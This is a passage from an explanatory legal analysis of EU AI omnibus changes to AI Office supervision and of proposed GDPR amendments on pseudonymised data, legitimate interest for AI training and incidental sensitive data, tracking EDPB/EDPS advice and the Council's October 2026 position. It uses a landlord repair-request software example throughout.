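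Their request for an EDPB observer seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board also failed (paragraph 29). The legislators did not amend Article 65, under which the EDPS is an observer and the Board can invite other bodies case by case. A permanent seat for the EDPB would have given the national DPAs, not just the EDPS, a regular voice when the Board discusses sandboxes or other matters that involve personal data.

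### The limits of the AI Office's powers

The original Act let the AI Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. The Commission wanted the AI Office to be the only supervisor of these systems and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

The EDPB and EDPS saw advantages in central supervision, but worried that national authorities would be powerless if the AI Office did not act (paragraph 33). They also wanted a clearer definition of the models that trigger the Office's exclusive competence, and close coordination with DPAs where systems endanger privacy.

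The adopted Article 75 defines the AI Office's jurisdiction more precisely, though by type of system and company, not by type of model. It covers companies in the same group and excludes AI related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems from financial institutions and public authorities. Deployers remain under national supervision unless they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

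A single tool can therefore have several supervisors. If the company in the CV example built its tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the company, the national market surveillance authority would supervise the hospital's use of the tool, and the DPA would supervise the use of applicants' data. If the company used another firm's model, the national authority would normally supervise both the company and the hospital under the AI Act.

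National market surveillance authorities can now ask the AI Office to investigate, if they give well-founded reasons. The AI Office must reply within four months and explain any refusal. This makes inaction more visible, but the national authority still cannot take over the case. Only market surveillance authorities can use this procedure, so a DPA without that role would have to persuade one to make the request. Article 75 requires the AI Office to consult other authorities involved in applying the AI Act "where appropriate", but does not specifically mention DPAs.

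The EDPS was also concerned about its own independence. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, insisted in the EDPB's press release that the AI Office's role must not affect the independent supervision of EU institutions. The proposal excluded those institutions' systems from the AI Office's competence only in a recital, but the authorities wanted the exclusion in Article 75 (paragraph 34).

The legislators kept it in a recital, now number 31. The practical risk is limited because Article 74(9) already makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. But Article 75, which gives the AI Office exclusive competence, has no matching exception. If the Commission built a general-purpose model and a translation tool based on it, a literal reading of Article 75 would let the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervise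 the Commission's own product. Article 74(9) and recital 31 clearly indicate that the EDPS should supervise it, but an explicit exception in Article 75 would have avoided the conflict.

### National authorities' statements

The national DPAs expressed a common position on the AI omnibus proposal through the EDPB, and some then publicised it themselves. The Maltese authority reposted the EDPB's press release, and the Romanian authority put a copy of the joint opinion on its website. The Croatian authority, AZOP, relayed the announcement in a notice titled *EDPB*, which added that Zdravko Vukić, the EDPB's vice-chair, had chaired part of the board's meeting from Zagreb. These publications repeat the joint position and are not separate national opinions.

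## Using personal data for AI under the proposed GDPR changes

The data omnibus would go further than the AI omnibus by changing which information counts as personal data and when companies may use it to build AI. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament does not have one yet, so the current GDPR still applies.

Four of the proposed changes matter most for AI.

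| Subject | Commission's proposal | Authorities' advice | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrow it in Article 4(1) | Reject | Keep Article 4(1), but add a rule on pseudonymised data in Article 25a |
| Deciding when pseudonymised data stop being personal | Commission rules under Article 41a | Reject | Guidance from the EDPB |
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI | New Article 88c | Unnecessary | Keep it as Article 88bis |
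| Sensitive data left in AI datasets and models | New exception in Article 9(2)(k) and 9(5) | Accept the aim, tighten the conditions | Accept, for incidental leftovers only |

In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), their press release on Joint Opinion 2/2026, the EDPB and EDPS supported other changes in the package, such as requiring companies to report only the more serious data breaches.

To see what the four changes would do, suppose a landlord wants software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. A software company will train its model on 200,000 old requests, about 4,000 of which mention someone's health, such as a child's asthma in a complaint about mould. Before handing the requests over, the landlord replaces names and addresses with codes and keeps the key that links them. In this example, the software is not high-risk, and the company develops it as its own product.

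### The definition of personal data

The GDPR applies to the software company's use of the requests only if they are personal data for that company. Article 4(1) currently defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) compares this wording with the Commission's amendment, under which information would not be personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another organisation does. The requests would remain personal data for the landlord, who has the key, but perhaps not for the software company.

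According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission said that its proposed change took account of case law from the EU's Court of Justice. The main case is *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the shareholders and creditors. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone. But the SRB could identify the people who had commented, so it still had to tell them who would receive their comments.

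The judgment therefore supports the Commission's basic idea that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. But the EDPB and EDPS objected that the proposal clearly went beyond the judgment and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. According to National Law Review, their opinion restates paragraphs 84 and 85 of the judgment, where the Court explained that data can become personal when an organisation passes them to someone who can identify the people concerned.

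Suppose the software company sends the coded requests to a repair firm to have the urgency ratings checked, and the firm's plumbers recognise the flats and tenants. Under the Court's approach, the software company is sharing personal data, but under the Commission's wording, the requests would not become personal for the software company merely because the repair firm could identify the tenants. The software company could share them without a legal basis, although the repair firm would have to follow the GDPR once it received them.

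Using codes would not be enough to take the software company outside the GDPR under either approach. The company would also have to consider other details that could identify someone. For example, a request about a broken stairlift might identify the only wheelchair user in a building.

The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations. It would do so through implementing acts, which are binding rules it adopts under an existing law. This could give companies a clearer test than they have now. But the authorities argued that the Commission should not make such decisions because they directly affect where data protection law applies. This objection is strong, since too lenient a rule could put data beyond the authorities' reach.

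The member states largely agreed with the authorities on both points. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had opposed the new definition since February and kept the existing one in October. They want the EDPB to explain how organisations should pseudonymise and anonymise data.

However, part of the Commission's idea returned in Article 25a. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If the third party passed the data to someone who could identify those people, it would be processing personal data. An organisation that processes data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR.

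Under Article 25a, the software company might therefore avoid the GDPR while it kept the requests to itself, but not when it sent them to the repair firm. Article 25a is closer to the judgment than the Commission's text is, but it would still write into the GDPR an exemption that companies currently have to derive from case law.

### Legitimate interest as a basis for AI

If the requests are personal data for the software company, it needs a legal basis. It could hardly get consent from everyone who has reported a leak in the past ten years, so it would probably rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. That involves a three-step test:

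1. The company must have a legitimate interest, such as developing a tool that speeds up urgent repairs.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose. If the model works equally well without tenants' phone numbers, the company has to remove them.
3. The tenants' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. It matters, for example, whether tenants could reasonably expect this use of their messages.

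The Commission's proposed Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Cornelißen notes that AI providers often do so already, though the practice has been legally disputed. The EDPB had accepted it in some cases in its December 2024 opinion on AI models (Opinion 28/2024), so the authorities saw no need for a new article. The trade publication PPC Land reports that, if legislators kept the article, the authorities wanted it to mention the three-step test explicitly.

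The Commission has a point that a provision in the GDPR would be more secure than an EDPB opinion, which does not bind the courts. But Article 88c would not settle whether a particular company passes the third step, which is the hardest question. In *Digital Omnibus*, the privacy organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, similarly concluded from the joint opinion that companies would still have to carry out the test.

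In April, the Council seemed ready to drop the article. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, used an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), to propose deleting it. Cyprus repeated the authorities' argument that the article added nothing and listed further concerns from member states: the GDPR is meant to apply to any technology, and singling out one legal basis could suggest that it ranks above the others. Some governments also doubted that AI developers could implement the unconditional right to object that the Commission had included.

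By October, under the Irish presidency, the article had returned as Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen, it would require safeguards for all AI processing of personal data and apply the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, whatever the legal basis.

This right is weaker than the one the Commission proposed. Under the Commission's version, a tenant would not have to give a reason when telling the software company to stop using her messages. Under Article 21, she would need grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company could refuse if it had compelling reasons to continue. But Article 21 mostly covers processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, so applying it to every legal basis would widen its scope.

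noyb's *AI* (2026) made the strongest criticism of the new article, calling it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail whenever they use data "in the context of AI", even if the data are decades old or come from people who were never their customers. It says the Council's safeguards add nothing because companies would have to respect them anyway. It also expects large American companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data.

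Cornelißen, by contrast, argues that the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). The article's reference to that provision makes his reading more convincing, and a company that skipped the test would take a considerable legal risk. But noyb is right to worry about how companies would use the article. The software company could argue that the legislators had already recognised AI development as a legitimate interest, and a DPA that wanted to stop the training would have to show why the tenants' interests weigh more. Mentioning the three-step test in the article, as the authorities suggested, would make it harder to misuse.

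### Sensitive data left in AI datasets

Legitimate interest does not lift the ban on using sensitive data, so the 4,000 requests that mention health create a separate problem. The company does not want this information and can try to filter it out, but a filter that catches 95% of these requests would still leave 200.

The GDPR has no specific exception for sensitive data that a company picks up incidentally. According to the certification scheme Europrivacy, the EDPB's guidelines on web scraping (the automated collection of data from websites) suggest that the Court's ruling in *GC and Others* may be relevant to such data. That case was about search engines, so an AI developer cannot be sure that a court would apply the ruling to its case.

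The Commission proposed an exception in Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in Article 9(5). The software company would first have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found health details in its datasets or its model, it would have to remove them. If removing them required disproportionate effort, such as retraining the model, the company would instead have to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

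The EDPB and EDPS welcomed the exception's aim but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout the system's life. In the example, a broadly worded exception could tempt the company to keep health details because they improve its rankings. If the company checked only the training data, it could miss details that tenants enter once the software is in use.

The Council followed this advice more closely than the advice on legitimate interest. The April note limited the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, where a company does not set out to use sensitive data, and described this as consistent with the joint opinion. Cornelißen reports that the October position keeps this limit. Companies could not collect sensitive data on purpose and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs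 or reaching third parties.

### How the new exception would work with Article 4a

The AI omnibus already lets organisations use sensitive data to test for bias, under the strict conditions of Article 4a of the AI Act. The proposed GDPR exception would cover a different situation.

| | Article 4a of the AI Act | Proposed GDPR exception |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding and correcting bias | Dealing with sensitive data that the company did not want |
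| Example | The ethnicity of 3,000 tenants | Health details left in 200 requests |
| First step | Show that other data would not be enough | Try to keep sensitive data out |
| Deletion | Once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | When the company finds the data, with a fallback if it cannot remove them |
| Status | In force since 27 July 2026 | Under negotiation |

To train the model, the software company uses the 200,000 requests on the basis of legitimate interest. For the 200 requests that still contain health details, it would also need the new exception.

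**Testing for ethnic bias.** The landlord worries that the software ranks problems reported by one ethnic group as less urgent, perhaps because those tenants describe them differently. To check, it wants to compare the rankings with the ethnicity of 3,000 tenants. Because this use of sensitive data is deliberate, the new exception would not apply and the landlord would have to rely on Article 4a. Its legal basis could again be legitimate interest.

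The project as a whole would then rely on both exceptions, and the two datasets should stay separate. If someone added the tenants' ethnicity to the training data, the company could not claim it had been left there by accident.

**Reusing health data to test for bias.** The software company might also want to test whether its model underrates requests from disabled tenants. If it searches for requests that mention health to use in the test, the use is no longer incidental. The company would then have to meet the conditions of Article 4a, including explaining why artificial requests would not work. It should do this before it starts searching, because under the new exception it would normally have to delete whatever it found.

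**Testing with pseudonymised data.** The safeguards in Article 4a protect sensitive personal data. If a narrower definition of personal data meant a pseudonymised dataset was no longer personal for the organisation holding it, that organisation would not need Article 4a to use it.

This would make little difference to the landlord, which has the key and can identify the tenants. Article 4a would still apply to the landlord's test, including the ban on passing the data to other parties. But suppose the software company buys 3,000 coded requests from a research firm, along with the ethnicity of the person who wrote each one. If the company could not identify these people, the Commission's definition would let it test its model without showing strict necessity or setting a date for deletion. The Council's Article 25a could have the same effect. If the company instead ran the landlord's test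 on the landlord's behalf, it would still be subject to the GDPR.

A company can already make a similar argument based on *EDPS v SRB*, but it has to rely on the facts of its own case. A general rule in the GDPR would make the argument easier. Legislators restored the strict necessity test in Article 4a only in July, and the data omnibus could let some companies avoid it. Legislators should clarify what happens to pseudonymised data in bias tests before adopting Article 25a.

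Guidance could help with the rest of the overlap. The EDPB and the Commission announced in 2025 that they were working on joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. These could explain when leftover data become test data, but they cannot change the definition of personal data.

### The Council vote and the next steps

The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and approved a revised text two weeks later. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 179-page mandate that also covers cookies, data sharing and cyber incident reporting.

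Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), but noyb wrote that the Council had approved the AI article "with the support of Germany". Both could be right if Germany supported that article but rejected the package as a whole. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern matters such as trade secrets, the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

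Parliament is further behind. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rijo cites noyb's count of 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, that would weaken privacy. Shortly before the Council vote, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

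Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Lithuania will then hold the Council presidency, making it the third government in little over a year to be in charge of the member states' position. Article 88c was removed and then restored under the first two.
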